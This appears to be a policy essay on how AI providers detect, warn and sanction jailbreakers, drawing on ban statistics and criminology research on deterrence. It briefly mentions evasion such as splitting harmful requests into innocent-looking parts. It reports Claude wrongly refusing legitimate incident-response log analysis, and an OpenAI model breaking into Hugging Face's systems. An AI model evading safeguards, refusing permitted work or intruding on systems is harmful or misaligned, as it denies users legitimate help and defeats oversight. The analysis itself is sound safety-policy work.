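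| Evidence against the account | Attackers | Others | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8,000 | 99,990 | 7.4% |
| Two flags, independent | 6,400 | 100 | 98.5% |
| Two flags, half of the flagged innocent users flagged again | 6,400 | 49,995 | 11.3% |

The second flag now adds very little evidence, although a provider that assumed the flags were independent would be almost certain it had caught an attacker. Further flags of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because they would identify the people who do the most security work.

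Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 gives concrete reasons to expect this. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. One, "high-risk dual use", covers hacking techniques that attackers use but that are also routine for people who test systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic says the two cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request seldom contains reliable evidence of either, so the provider may learn no more about them from ten requests than from one.

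Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers low-risk or benign, in what it calls a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is reasonable if the classifier can only refuse, because a mistaken refusal deprives the user of one answer, but the resulting blocks are poor evidence for a ban. A provider that deliberately blocks harmless requests should set a stricter threshold for counting a request against the account than for refusing it, so that those blocks add little or nothing to the account's score.

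A second signal would be more useful if the user's job were less likely to explain it, as with a stolen payment card, a match with the accounts of a known criminal group, or conversations that name a victim. None of these is conclusive, but each would give the provider evidence that another refused request for an exploit would not.

### What the ban figures leave out

Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The total more than doubled to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), then rose almost eightfold to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

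| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 11.4 million in the last row is a count of accounts banned for any reason, so it doesn't measure how many people tried to jailbreak the model. Anthropic also bans people for creating an account from a country it doesn't serve and for breaking its terms of service, and its usage policy covers much more than jailbreaking. A spammer with a thousand banned accounts is counted a thousand times. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, and it's impossible to tell from the published numbers whether the jump came from more misuse, more users, better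 detection or stricter rules.

Overturned bans are no better as a measure of mistakes. They made up 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, which would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, because an honest user with years of saved work has more reason to appeal than a criminal who can open another account. It could be higher if reviewers reject many valid appeals. Some appeals may also have been decided in a later period than the ban.

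The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled as the number of bans rose sharply. Anthropic may have acted on weaker evidence and made proportionally more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous or more careful. Finding out which explanation is right would require re-examining a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

### Two kinds of mistake at OpenAI

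On 5 June 2026 OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". According to Pulsetic's log of the notices, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), OpenAI marked the incident as resolved in under three hours, but was still finding more affected users that evening and closed the matter the next morning. OpenAI said it had restored access and emailed the affected users, but it did not give the cause or say how many users were affected.

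Some users say the repair was incomplete. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student reports being banned on the same day and getting no reply after several days of emails. *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, by a subscriber of three years, describes a suspension on 25 June followed only by automated rejections. Neither claim has independent support. OpenAI did acknowledge an error on 25 June, but its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) concerns lost subscriptions and does not mention suspensions.

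The base-rate calculation can't predict an incident like that of 5 June. If the cause was a software fault, the suspended users may not have sent anything suspicious, and better classifiers would not have protected them. A provider that automates suspension needs a limit on how many accounts it can suspend in an hour before a person reviews them, and a quick way to reverse all the suspensions.

The case that began in October 2026 was a disagreement about which uses should be allowed. A security researcher known as log4j had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse-engineer his Samsung television, working out how its software functions from the finished product. OpenAI then banned him for "cyber abuse". Others who had asked Codex to analyse hardware or their own code reported warnings and restrictions, according to Koebler (2026) in *Reverse Engineer Anything*. People were using these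 methods to revive devices their makers had abandoned and to remove advertising from televisions.

Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI restored his account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). He had lost access to the account and about $500 in credit for eleven days. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

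The user said he had only studied his own device, an engineer said the rules allowed it, and the company withdrew the ban without explaining why it had imposed it. OpenAI may have had other evidence about the account that it never made public. But if reverse engineering was the trigger, the detector flagged behavior that the company says no rule prohibits, and this came to light only because a well-known researcher complained publicly. A less prominent user with the same complaint might have waited longer for the ban to be lifted.

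Defenders have the same problem with refusals. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. 新智元 reports that Claude often refused, apparently because its safeguards misclassified the attack logs as an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign. A provider that counted those refusals as attempted misuse would have accumulated false evidence against the victim of the attack.

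### Reasons, appeals and protection for researchers

The easiest remedy is to tell users which activity led to the sanction. "Cyber abuse" could describe almost anything a security researcher does, and log4j could only guess that it meant the television. A useful notice would name the rule, the approximate date and the type of activity, which is enough for an honest user to explain the context. It need not quote the flagged request, since that would help an attacker work out what triggers the detector.

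The usefulness of an appeal depends on who reviews it. Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach an appeal form, and most can also export their data, though the violation may limit what they get. It warns that replies are taking longer than usual. The 398,000 appeals of early 2026 average about 2,200 a day, and if each took fifteen minutes to review, they would require about 550 hours of work a day. A company facing that volume will be tempted to automate the answers. But a model that reads the same conversations as the first detector is likely to make the same mistake, for the same reason the researcher's second flag was worthless. An appeal adds information when the user can submit something new, such as a contract to test the system in question, and someone checks it.

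Researchers need protection before they begin, because a successful appeal doesn't give them back the weeks they lost. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect public-interest researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour matters more to most people in this position, and a promise not to sue would not have helped log4j. One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. A provider can reduce this risk by protecting conduct it can check, such as registering the work in advance, reporting the findings privately and not using them against anyone.

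Bounty programmes offer a narrower protection of this kind. Anthropic runs one on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who find security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Submitting a jailbreak distinguishes a researcher from someone who keeps it secret, but by then the researcher may have sent hundreds of requests that look like misuse. Anthropic's announcement contains no promise about the accounts used to find the jailbreaks. To get more reports, a programme could register researchers' accounts before testing starts and exclude their flags from the score as long as the testing stays within agreed limits.

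Verified access comes closer to addressing the cause of mistaken sanctions because it provides the missing evidence about who is asking. OpenAI concedes that sanctioning whole accounts is "a coarse tool" when the same work can serve attackers or defenders, and gives this as its reason for expanding its trusted access programmes. One of them, Daybreak Blue, is for cybersecurity defenders. In OpenAI's tests, it raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorised attack exercises. Access is still limited, as Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also continues to monitor these users.

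Verification could also make flags on everyone else more informative. In the last row of the base-rate table, 49,995 innocent users had two flags. If nine in ten of them were verified defenders whose ordinary work no longer raised flags, about 5,000 would remain, and the share of twice-flagged accounts belonging to attackers would rise from 11% to 56%. This assumes that no attacker gets verified. An approved account would be valuable to steal, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individuals to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

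The completion rates measure what verified users can do, but not who can get verified. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and is extending the scheme in phases to individuals who prove their identity. A security firm with a legal department will find verification easier than a student in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk. Someone who wants to remove the advertisements from their television may not consider themselves a security researcher, or see why they should send identity documents to an AI company to do it. According to Koebler, people who reverse-engineer their own devices are already moving to models they can run themselves, where no provider will ban them or notice if one of them is Daniel.

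## Choosing how quickly and how severely to escalate

Once an account's score is high enough to justify a sanction, the provider must decide when to act and how severely. It could impose a mild sanction after a few flagged requests, such as removing advanced features for a day, or wait until the evidence is overwhelming and ban the account permanently.

Suppose losing those features for a day costs Daniel the equivalent of $10, and a ban costs him $200. In the earlier formula, a 20% chance of losing the features after each failed attempt is equivalent to a 1% chance of a ban, since both cost him $2 on average.

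Early, light sanctions rest on weaker evidence than later, heavier ones, so they reach more legitimate users but harm each one less. People may also respond differently to a likely small loss than to an unlikely large one, even when the average loss is the same. Criminologists have studied that question for decades.

### Being caught and being punished

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews five studies of the threat of prison that he considers convincing. Four of them examined harsher sentences and found small effects or none. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes faced at least 25 years for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one strike. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing fall in offending when young people reached the age at which they faced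 the heavier penalties of adult courts.

In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a small initial punishment deters a good deal, but that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little.

The evidence on policing more consistently shows that putting more police on the street leads to fewer serious crimes. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing affects less, changed less.

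Nagin's view is that the certainty of being caught deters. He thinks the usual summary, that certainty deters more than severity, is too loose. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and the judge imposes a sentence. Almost all the evidence concerns the first probability, and he says the research doesn't address whether making prison mandatory after arrest would deter anyone.

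The probability of arrest may matter more partly because an arrest harms the person whatever the court does later. Family and friends find out, and the person may lose a job or social standing.

For a jailbreaker, the chain has only two main links, the model's refusal and the provider's action on it. Suppose the model refuses 99% of Daniel's harmful requests and the provider acts on 5% of those refusals. Each attempt then has a 0.99 × 0.05, or just under 5%, chance of bringing a sanction. Raising the refusal rate to 99.9% would barely change that chance, while acting on 10% of refusals would double it. A provider with a good model can therefore raise the chance much further only by acting on more refusals, and Nagin's evidence doesn't cover that link. A refusal also harms Daniel far less than an arrest would, since nobody he knows will hear about it.

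The trial with the unpaid fines is a closer match. The court already knew who hadn't paid, just as the provider knows whose requests it refused. A credible, unpleasant consequence changed people's behaviour, but the court could find them and lock them up.

Acting early also affects how risky users think another attempt is, whatever the severity of the response. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, explains that people respond to the risk they perceive, and that being sanctioned changes their estimate of it. By the same reasoning, after twenty refusals with no further consequence, Daniel learns that the twenty-first attempt is probably safe.

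### Hawaii's HOPE programme

Ordinary probation in Hawaii was close to the policy of waiting and then acting severely. Officers tested people for drugs only at scheduled appointments, typically once a month. They could respond to a violation with encouragement or ask a court to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison.

In 2004 Judge Steven Alm began an alternative called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). At an initial hearing, the judge warned each person that every violation would lead to an immediate but short jail stay. Participants phoned a hotline every morning to learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. At first they were tested at least once a week. Those who failed a test went before a judge, usually within 72 hours, and typically spent a few days in jail. Repeated violations brought longer stays and eventually compulsory treatment.

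Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report a trial that randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Over a year, the HOPE group missed 9% of appointments, compared with 23% in the other group, and failed 13% of drug tests, compared with 46%. Courts sentenced the HOPE group to an average of 138 days behind bars, compared with 267 for the other group.

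The judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths for violations, and later violation rates did not depend on the length. The judges did not assign the lengths at random, but the finding fits Nagin's view that a short sanction can provide most of the deterrent effect.

HOPE also sorted people by how they behaved. In an earlier pilot, 60% of participants had no positive drug test in the year after their warning. About 20% had two or more, and 10% had three or more. Hawken and Kleiman call this sorting "behavioral triage", because it reserved treatment for people who had shown that sanctions alone weren't enough. A provider could use mild restrictions in the same way and reserve human review for users who carry on after two of them.

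But a positive drug test is much better evidence than a refused request. HOPE sent contested tests to a laboratory and released the person while waiting for the result. If a provider penalized every flagged user as quickly as HOPE did, most of those penalized would be innocent, unless its classifiers were far better than those in the earlier examples.

### The replication in four counties

HOPE-like programmes spread to 28 US states by January 2015, and the Justice Department funded a larger trial. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports on 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas who were randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation. It did not find the large differences seen in Hawaii.

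| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

In the four counties, 82% of the HOPE group went to jail at some point, compared with 56% of the others. The HOPE group spent an average of 47 days there, compared with 33 for the others, and cost more to supervise. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's guide to what works in criminal justice, rates the replicated programme "Ineffective".

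HOPE did change some of the behaviour it monitored most closely. Participants missed fewer appointments and were less likely to fail a drug test the researchers gave, although only 149 people took that test at the twelve-month interview. They also had more recorded violations, at least partly because officers tested them more than five times as often. If a provider increased monitoring and sanctions together, its violation count could also rise while misuse fell.

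Poor execution doesn't explain the disappointing result. The counties followed the design closely. They often failed to hold a hearing within three days of a violation, but held one within a week in about three-quarters of cases. *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (2020) describes a smooth start, apart from a clash with the existing organisational culture at one site.

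Lattimore and colleagues put more weight on the ordinary probation that HOPE was compared with. In two counties it rarely ended in revocation, so HOPE had little room to improve on it. In one, officers could already impose short jail stays without a judge. In the trial's records, jail was the next recorded event after about 46% of violations under ordinary probation in Oregon, but only about 13% in Arkansas and Texas. According to CrimeSolutions, Arkansas and Texas were also the two places where HOPE participants had significantly fewer arrests than the comparison group. That is what one would expect if certainty of punishment deters and the Oregon comparison group already faced a fair amount of it. But four sites are too few to establish the pattern, and HOPE participants in Arkansas were also more likely to have a new conviction.

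The threat behind the small sanctions differed too. Alm's standard warning was that those who kept violating could go to prison for 5, 10 or 20 years. In at least two of the replication counties, revocation could bring only about 90 days. A few days in jail may therefore have worked in Hawaii partly because people saw them as a step towards something much worse. A provider's early restrictions would similarly do little to deter someone who didn't mind eventually losing the account.

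Alm objects that the replication left out rehabilitation. He says HOPE always assumed a strong rehabilitative approach to probation, with sanctions in support. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's description of the programme included no such assumption, and that the four counties also assessed people's needs and referred them to treatment.

The first result may also have been unusually good. A longer follow-up in Hawaii found that 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the others had faced a new charge, a difference that could be due to chance. Revocations were still about half as common in the HOPE group (13% versus 27%). A separate trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime.

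Finally, the participants may have differed. From a limited number of interviews, Lattimore and colleagues suggest that HOPE suited newcomers who badly wanted to stay out of jail and older offenders who were tired of it. Those in the middle of a criminal career were used to jail and had little in their lives for a short stay to disrupt. Although this is a hypothesis, jailbreakers include a similar group, paid criminals who treat a lost account as a business expense.

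Mild sanctions that reliably follow a violation can change the behaviour that an enforcer watches, but the evidence that they reduce other offending is much weaker than it looked in 2009. For a provider, this supports starting with small sanctions, mainly because they take few resources to apply and do limited harm when applied by mistake. It is not a good reason to expect them to turn most persistent jailbreakers into ordinary users.

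### Concentrating a small review team

HOPE began with about three dozen people, few enough for the court to keep its promise to all of them. Kleiman developed the theory behind starting small with Beau Kilmer, and explains it in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

In the example there, Al and Bob must each obey a rule that costs $10 to follow. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of the penalty, an average loss of $7.50, so both prefer to break it. Now the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, Al will be punished. Al is then certain to be punished if he breaks it, so he obeys. That would leave Bob as the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. The enforcer gets both to comply without punishing anyone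 or hiring more staff.

A provider's review team faces the same shortage. Suppose 100 persistent jailbreakers each gain $10 a week from misusing a service and must spend $30 to get back in after a suspension. The team can investigate and suspend 20 accounts a week. If it picks them at random, each jailbreaker loses an average of $6 a week, less than the $10 gain, so they all continue even though the team is working at full capacity.

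Instead, the provider notifies 20 of the accounts that any further violation will be reviewed first. Their owners would now be sure to lose $30 if they broke the rules again, so they stop. That leaves all 20 of the team's reviews for the other accounts. The provider then notifies a second group and a third.

| Groups notified | Still violating | Chance of suspension in a week | Average weekly loss |
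|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | $6.00 |
| One | 80 | 25% | $7.50 |
| Two | 60 | 33% | $10.00 |
| Three | 40 | 50% | $15.00 |

After the third group, the remaining 40 would lose more than they gain by continuing, so they stop without a notice. The same 20 reviews then keep misuse low, because anyone who starts again will be one of very few violators and so is likely to be reviewed.

Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, add that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market has grown. With the same numbers, if the provider had started when there were only 50 jailbreakers, random reviews would have cost each of them $12 a week on average, and the provider would not have needed to target anyone. This is a reason to put reviewers on a new jailbreak in its first days, before many people have copied it.

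The example depends heavily on its assumptions. The abstract of Kleiman and Kilmer's paper, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), limits the claim to offenders who are "sufficiently deterrable". If regaining access costs $5 instead of $30, even a guaranteed suspension costs less than the $10 gain, and nobody stops.

A stubborn minority can also use up the team's reviews. Suppose six people in each group of 20 ignore the notice and return every week on new accounts that the provider recognises. After three groups, they take up 18 of the 20 reviews. That leaves two for the 40 jailbreakers who have had no notice, which lowers their average loss to $1.50, and the provider can't keep its promise to a fourth group. Misuse never collapses as it did in the table, although the provider has still stopped 42 people, whereas random reviews stopped none.

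The order in which the provider picks the groups doesn't matter in this model, but it would in reality. The people behind the most dangerous accounts may be the least likely to be put off, which complicates the obvious choice of starting with them. The provider could suspend those accounts outright and use the notices on people who have more to lose.

### Three strikes for music downloads

France tried a graduated response on a much larger population that had easy ways around it. Under a 2009 law known as HADOPI, internet users received formal warnings the first two times they were caught sharing copyrighted files, and a third time could lead to legal action.

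In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared changes in iTunes sales in France with those in a group of other European countries. They conclude that growing public awareness of France's anti-piracy law raised French sales by 22% to 25%. Their method assumes that French sales would otherwise have followed the same path as sales in the other countries.

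Critics questioned that assumption. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the law, pointed to the spread of the iPhone in France as another explanation in *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012). But Danaher and colleagues found larger increases in heavily pirated genres than in others, which the iPhone would explain only if its new owners preferred those genres. Danaher and colleagues got their data from the four major record labels. They disclosed that the industry body IFPI had paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version, and said that they had done the research independently.

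Economists who surveyed French internet users, however, found that the law had neither deterred people from downloading illegally nor reduced how much downloaders took. Some users who understood the law well had moved from the file-sharing networks that the authorities monitored to other illegal sources. In a 2014 review of graduated-response schemes in several countries, the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin found little evidence that they reduced infringement.

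These results conflict less than they seem to. Sales could rise because a modest number of people bought a few more songs, even if most downloaders carried on or switched to another source. The survey relied on people to report their own illegal behaviour, and it could easily have missed an effect of that size. Danaher, Smith and Telang complained that others had read too much into their findings, which addressed only whether the law had increased iTunes sales.

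The result that matters depends on the policy's purpose. A record label may be satisfied with higher sales whether or not piracy falls. For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent is users returning to permitted requests, which is welcome but is little evidence about the few who wanted something dangerous. If the informed minority in France moved their piracy elsewhere, the provider should expect its most capable jailbreakers to move elsewhere too.

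### When a sanction makes things worse

In 1993 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed that a sanction can increase offending, not just fail to reduce it. He called this reaction defiance. His theory predicts it when people consider the sanction unfair, have weak ties to whoever is imposing it, and respond with anger instead of shame. It predicts that people with stronger ties who accept the sanction as fair will offend less.

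The best-known support comes from an experiment on arrests for domestic assault in Milwaukee. Raymond Paternoster and colleagues reanalysed its data in 1997 and found that arrested men who thought the police had treated them fairly committed fewer assaults afterwards than those who didn't. However, the experiment randomised arrests but not fair treatment, so men who were more likely to reoffend may also have been quicker to call the police unfair.

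Nagin's review provides weaker support. He concludes that prison, compared with milder sentences, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. Defiance could cause an increase, but so could losing a job or making criminal friends in prison.

The interviews in the HOPE replication fit the theory less well. Most people who had broken the rules thought their punishment was fair, yet the programme didn't reduce arrests. Some newcomers thought HOPE was unfair but said it had given them a chance to change, while some mid-career offenders thought it was fair but ignored it. Perceived fairness seems to have been neither enough to change behaviour nor always necessary. The interviews included too few people to refute Sherman, and they couldn't show how the same people would have reacted to harsher or more arbitrary treatment.

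The theory is plausible for jailbreakers but has not been tested on them. Many hobbyists have weak ties to the provider and friends who admire a successful jailbreak, so an unexplained ban might give them a grievance and an audience for it. The researcher whom OpenAI banned after he studied his own television complained publicly, and the company would presumably want him on its side. Sanctions that are both severe and mistaken carry the greatest risk, which is another reason to keep the early steps small and easy to reverse.

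### Jailbreakers are not on probation

A probationer is a known person under a court's control, whereas Daniel can ignore a restriction and log out, and this difference affects almost everything above. If a probationer in Honolulu misses a drug test, the judge issues a warrant and the police look for him.

Anonymity removes the social consequences that may explain why getting caught deters people. It also hides the sanction from other users. Probation officers in the Hawaii pilot reported that some people on ordinary probation improved after seeing HOPE participants arrested in the waiting room. Jailbreakers learn about another user's ban only if that user talks about it.

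Referral to the police, the last and most severe step, is a much weaker threat to a criminal abroad than to someone in a country whose police will act on it. Without that threat, the early sanctions lead only to losing an account, and they may deter people no better than HOPE's did in counties where revocation meant 90 days.

Automation changes what counts as swift. A hearing within 72 hours is quick for a person who takes drugs once a week, but a program can make thousands of attempts in that time. Restrictions also don't deter a program, although they might deter its operator. Against automated attacks, the provider needs limits that take effect within seconds and work whether or not anyone reads the notice.

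A jailbreaker's ability to switch to another model may matter most. Some French downloaders apparently switched to other sources, but HOPE participants could not choose a more lenient judge.

Small, prompt sanctions are most likely to work on users who resemble probationers, such as a verified security researcher or an employee on a company account. These users have a known identity, a reason to stay and access that would be hard to replace. The user of an anonymous account opened last week has none of these, so if they ask for help with a nerve agent, the provider should block the account during the human review instead of starting with a mild restriction.

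## Warning users before a sanction

Before restricting an account, a provider can tell the user what will happen if the violations continue. A warning takes almost no effort to send, and someone who receives it by mistake loses no access.

When the model refuses Daniel, he learns that one request has failed, but not whether the provider has recorded it against him. A warning shows him that the provider has noticed his repeated attempts. If he thought the rules allowed what he asked for, he can learn from the warning that they don't. The provider can also state the next consequence, so that he can compare it with what he hopes to gain.

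In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain that, to work, a warning must reach people, get their attention and make sense to them. It must then change their view of what they stand to gain and lose, and they must know how to avoid the threatened penalty.

### Stopping, doing less and hiding better

Criminologists call deterrence absolute when a threat makes someone give up an offence completely, and restrictive when the person keeps offending but does it less often, less seriously or more carefully. CrimeSolutions' *Deterrent Effect of a Warning Banner in a Computer System* emphasises the greater care, describing offenders who change their behaviour to reduce the chance of detection and punishment.

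After a warning, Daniel might make half as many attempts, ask for something less harmful, or split his request into innocent-looking parts. The provider would record fewer flags in all three cases, but if Daniel splits up the request, he may still get his password stealer.

### Banners on decoy computers

Some of the most relevant experiments used decoy computers, which researchers connect to the internet so that intruders will break into them. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one with 86 computers and one with 502. The researchers randomly set each computer to show either a warning banner or no banner after an intruder got in. They recorded 1,058 intrusions in the smaller experiment and 3,768 in the larger.

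The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or break in less often. It shortened repeated visits less on computers with high bandwidth, perhaps because a fast connection makes a computer more useful to an attacker.

A shorter visit is only an improvement if the intruder does less during it, so Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, looked at whether intruders typed any commands. A surveillance banner made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first intrusions, but again did not reduce the number of intrusions. The effect on commands could matter a good deal because, as START (2015), a research consortium at the University of Maryland, pointed out, an intruder has to enter commands to damage a system or steal from it.

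Wilson and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. CrimeSolutions reviewed the same study and found no statistically significant effect, even on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit. The conclusions probably differ because the original finding applied to longer visits, and an effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than one across all intrusions.

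Another experiment covered 300 internet addresses at a large American university. The banner had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions, according to David Maimon of the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, note critics' objection that the researchers in such experiments couldn't distinguish people from bots. Random assignment provides good evidence that the banner shortened the visits, but not that it frightened anyone, because an unexpected screen of text might just have interrupted a script. But if many of the intruders were programs, the effect on people could be larger than the average suggests.

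According to START, Maimon said the 2014 findings should apply to most computers except those of governments and financial institutions, which attract more sophisticated hackers. The findings would presumably also not apply to a state-backed team trying to jailbreak a model.

### Suspension warnings on Twitter

A Twitter user has an account to lose, unlike an intruder on someone else's computer. In the summer of 2020, Yildirim and colleagues identified users who had posted hateful language and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then searched the suspended users' followers for people who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. They found 4,327 and randomly assigned each to receive one of six warnings or none.

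Each warning was a single public tweet from an account with about 100 followers. It mentioned the suspended user and told the recipient that hateful language could get them suspended too. Over the next week, the share of tweets containing hateful language fell by 0.7 percentage points among those warned, from an average of about 7%, which is a reduction of a tenth. At the sample's average of eight tweets a day, that amounts to less than half a hateful tweet per person over the week.

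Of the six wordings tested, a polite one seemed to work best, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" and went on to mention suspension. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), it reduced hateful language by 15% to 20%, but the warnings' effect had disappeared a month later.

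Neither of the two warnings that emphasised what users would lose with their accounts had an effect distinguishable from zero, which is surprising if users were responding to the threat of suspension. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may instead have made users think about their language. The experiment counted words from a fixed list, so a user who switched to a coded insult would have appeared to improve.

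Yildirim and colleagues found no sign that warnings made anyone more hateful, which is mildly reassuring given Sherman's theory of defiance. They also found no evidence that anonymous users responded differently from others. But the warnings came from strangers, so the experiment couldn't test whether an official notice from Twitter would have been more credible or provoked more anger. It also couldn't test the effect of a private message.

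### Warnings about illegal sexual material

A person who is about to do something for the first time may be easier to influence than someone who already has the habit. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested this with a fake site for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger, as a lawful substitute for child sexual abuse material. They advertised the site on a bodybuilding website that they had built and promoted to young Australian men.

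The 419 people who clicked the advert either went straight to the fake site's entrance or first saw one of four full-screen warnings. Without a warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". A message that police could trace users through their IP addresses worked nearly as well. Messages about harm to viewers or to the women shown were less effective. After the weakest warning, 38% turned back, compared with 27% of those who saw none. Because the control group saw no message, some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself.

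Later trials produced similar results. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, tested 528 men on a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. CrimeSolutions, which rates such messages "Effective", reports that 60% of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning about the law.

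*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones. About three-quarters of the control group tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of each group that saw a warning. Both kinds of warning reduced attempts, so the threat of punishment can't be the whole explanation.

These effects are large, but each trial measured whether someone clicked "enter" shortly after seeing an advert. Someone who turned back could have looked for similar material elsewhere an hour later.

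The reThink project used warnings on a real service for much longer. From February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to UK users whose search terms suggested they wanted child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of searches triggering a warning fell during the project.

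The share was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot, and 0.080% a year later. When the operators switched the chatbot off in July 2023, it was 0.088%. This suggests the chatbot helped, but after they switched it back on, the share was not significantly different from its level before the chatbot existed, though that last period was short. The evaluators also had no data from before the original warning, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning itself.

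Of the 2.18 million sessions that triggered a warning, almost 82% triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist" group, but some of these users may not have stopped. A session is recorded in one browser, so a person who came back on another device would start a new session. The evaluators acknowledge that some people may also have moved to another site. About 0.15% of the sessions triggered more than seven warnings, and their users seemed unaffected.

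Few people accepted the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot more than two million times, and users asked it for information about the support service 1,656 times. Interest declined, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. Some of those who contacted the helpline were terrified that the police were coming, while others wanted technical help removing the warning. Several people who typed replies to the chatbot insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

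### Police advertisements

Police have also tried warning people who are still looking for a way to offend. "Booter" services knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding them with traffic, usually for $10 to $20 a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal.

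Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on targets in the UK and the United States. Attacks had grown steadily in both countries during 2017. While the adverts ran, attacks kept rising in the United States but levelled off in the UK. Growth in the UK resumed after a spike in August. Collier and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to the adverts, but nobody randomised who saw them.

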